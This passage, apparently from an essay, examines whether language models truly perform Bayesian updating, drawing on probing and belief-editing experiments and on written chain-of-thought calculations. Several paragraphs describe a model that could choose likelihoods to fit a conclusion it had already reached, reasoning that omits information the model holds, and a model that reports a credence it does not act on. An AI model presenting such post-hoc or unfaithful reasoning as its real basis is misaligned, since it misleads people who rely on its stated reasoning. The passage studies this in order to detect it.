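Tsvilodub and colleagues put each model's decoded beliefs into this formula. For the Bayes-trained model, the formula matched the Bayesian Assistant 86% of the time, barely more than the model's own 84%. For the answer-trained model, it reached 78%, so that model contained useful information that its recommendations did not reflect. Copying the Bayes-trained model's beliefs into the answer-trained model raised the latter's score on the editing test from 0.52 to 0.61, and copying in the other direction lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The two models therefore differ both in their beliefs and in how they use them.

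The paper concludes that both trained models meet the requirements for acting and representing. The Bayes-trained model also partly meets the requirements for using beliefs and forming choices, which the other model does not. The Bayes-trained model's recommendations are about as good as its imperfect beliefs allow, but it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". This partial success may not extend to other models, since the editing test had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B, although Bayesian training had improved the recommendations of both.

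A Bayesian can revise its credences after each choice or process all the choices at the end, with the same result. In a further experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the connections between parts of the conversation to see which method the model used. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when they allowed only the route that suits processing everything at the end, and to 0.56 when they allowed only the step-by-step route. The model seems closer to processing everything at the end. If so, it may work out a new credence from the whole conversation each time instead of updating a running one. Neither method describes the model fully, since both restrictions reduced accuracy.

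### If the outputs agree everywhere

If a system gave the correct posterior for every prior, likelihood and piece of evidence, it would be reasonable to say that nothing more could matter. Bayes' rule specifies the posterior but not how to compute it. A patient is equally well served whether the doctor reaches the correct posterior with a formula, a printed chart or a count of 1,000 imaginary patients. The two routes that Tsvilodub and colleagues compared would also give identical posteriors if a system carried them out exactly, so insisting on one seems arbitrary.

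Testers can check agreement with Bayes' rule in only a finite number of cases and have to infer the rest. The system's mechanism is evidence about the cases they have not tried. For example, the network without attention in its top layers was almost perfect at 20 steps. Someone who knew that it lacked a part needed for longer sequences would have trusted it less at 30 steps than someone who had seen only its results at 20.

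Knowing the mechanism also helps in fixing a model. A bad recommendation may come from a wrong belief or from a correct belief that the model fails to use. These faults can produce the same recommendation but need different training to correct. Tsvilodub and colleagues could tell them apart in the answer-trained model only because they examined its beliefs separately from its choices.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The mechanism would make no practical difference if outputs agreed in every possible case. But tests cover only some cases, so the mechanism does matter in practice. It matters most for systems that will face unfamiliar situations, such as an automated scientist or a guardrail that judges new kinds of action.

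### When the model writes out the calculation

When a language model writes out Bayes' rule or runs code for it, anyone can read the calculation, which seems to show that the model is computing the answer rather than imitating it. The model also passes the transfer test easily. If the base rate falls from 30% to 5%, it enters 0.05 in place of 0.30 and gets 17%. The numbers in the text can also take the place of internal states. Li and colleagues found that models' answers followed a written count of coin tosses even when the count was wrong, so the answers depended on the written step.

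The difficulty is that on most real questions the model has to supply the prior and the likelihoods itself. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that a supplier will deliver late, and then learns that the supplier has not answered an email. The posterior depends on how likely the model thinks this silence is in each case:

| Chance of silence if late | Chance of silence if on time | Posterior for a late delivery |
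|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 15% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% |

A model that has already reached 50% by some other method can pick the middle row and present a flawless calculation. The arithmetic then only justifies an estimate that the model formed without Bayes' rule.

However, an update can still be Bayesian when its inputs are guesses. People guess their likelihoods too, and the clinic program updated correctly even though its prior, a base rate of 60%, was wrong. A test that also required well-founded likelihoods would be measuring knowledge of suppliers, which is separate from the ability to update.

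Researchers can test whether the guesses came before the conclusion by asking for the likelihoods before telling the model what happened. The model then can't adjust the numbers to suit the outcome. If it gives 60% and 15% for silence, the likelihoods for a reply must be 40% and 85%, and a reply would lower the chance of a late delivery from 20% to about 11%. If a separate conversation produces quite different likelihoods for the same question, the model had no stable belief for the evidence to update.

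Written reasoning may also make correct points but leave out decisive information that the model has. In the task with reciprocal partners, GPT-4o's token probabilities put nearly 99% on the right answer where the evidence was strong. When Dalal and colleagues asked it to think step by step, it correctly explained that every number has a different partner but did not notice the reciprocal pattern, and only 9% of its answers were right. This result comes from one prompt and an older model, and the two percentages cover different sets of questions.

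How the model uses the result also matters. If it takes the 50% as its starting point when the next email arrives, and orders from another supplier once the risk passes a set threshold, the number functions as a credence, at least within that conversation. If the model reports 50% but then acts as though the delivery were certain to arrive on time, the code has updated a figure that the model does not use.
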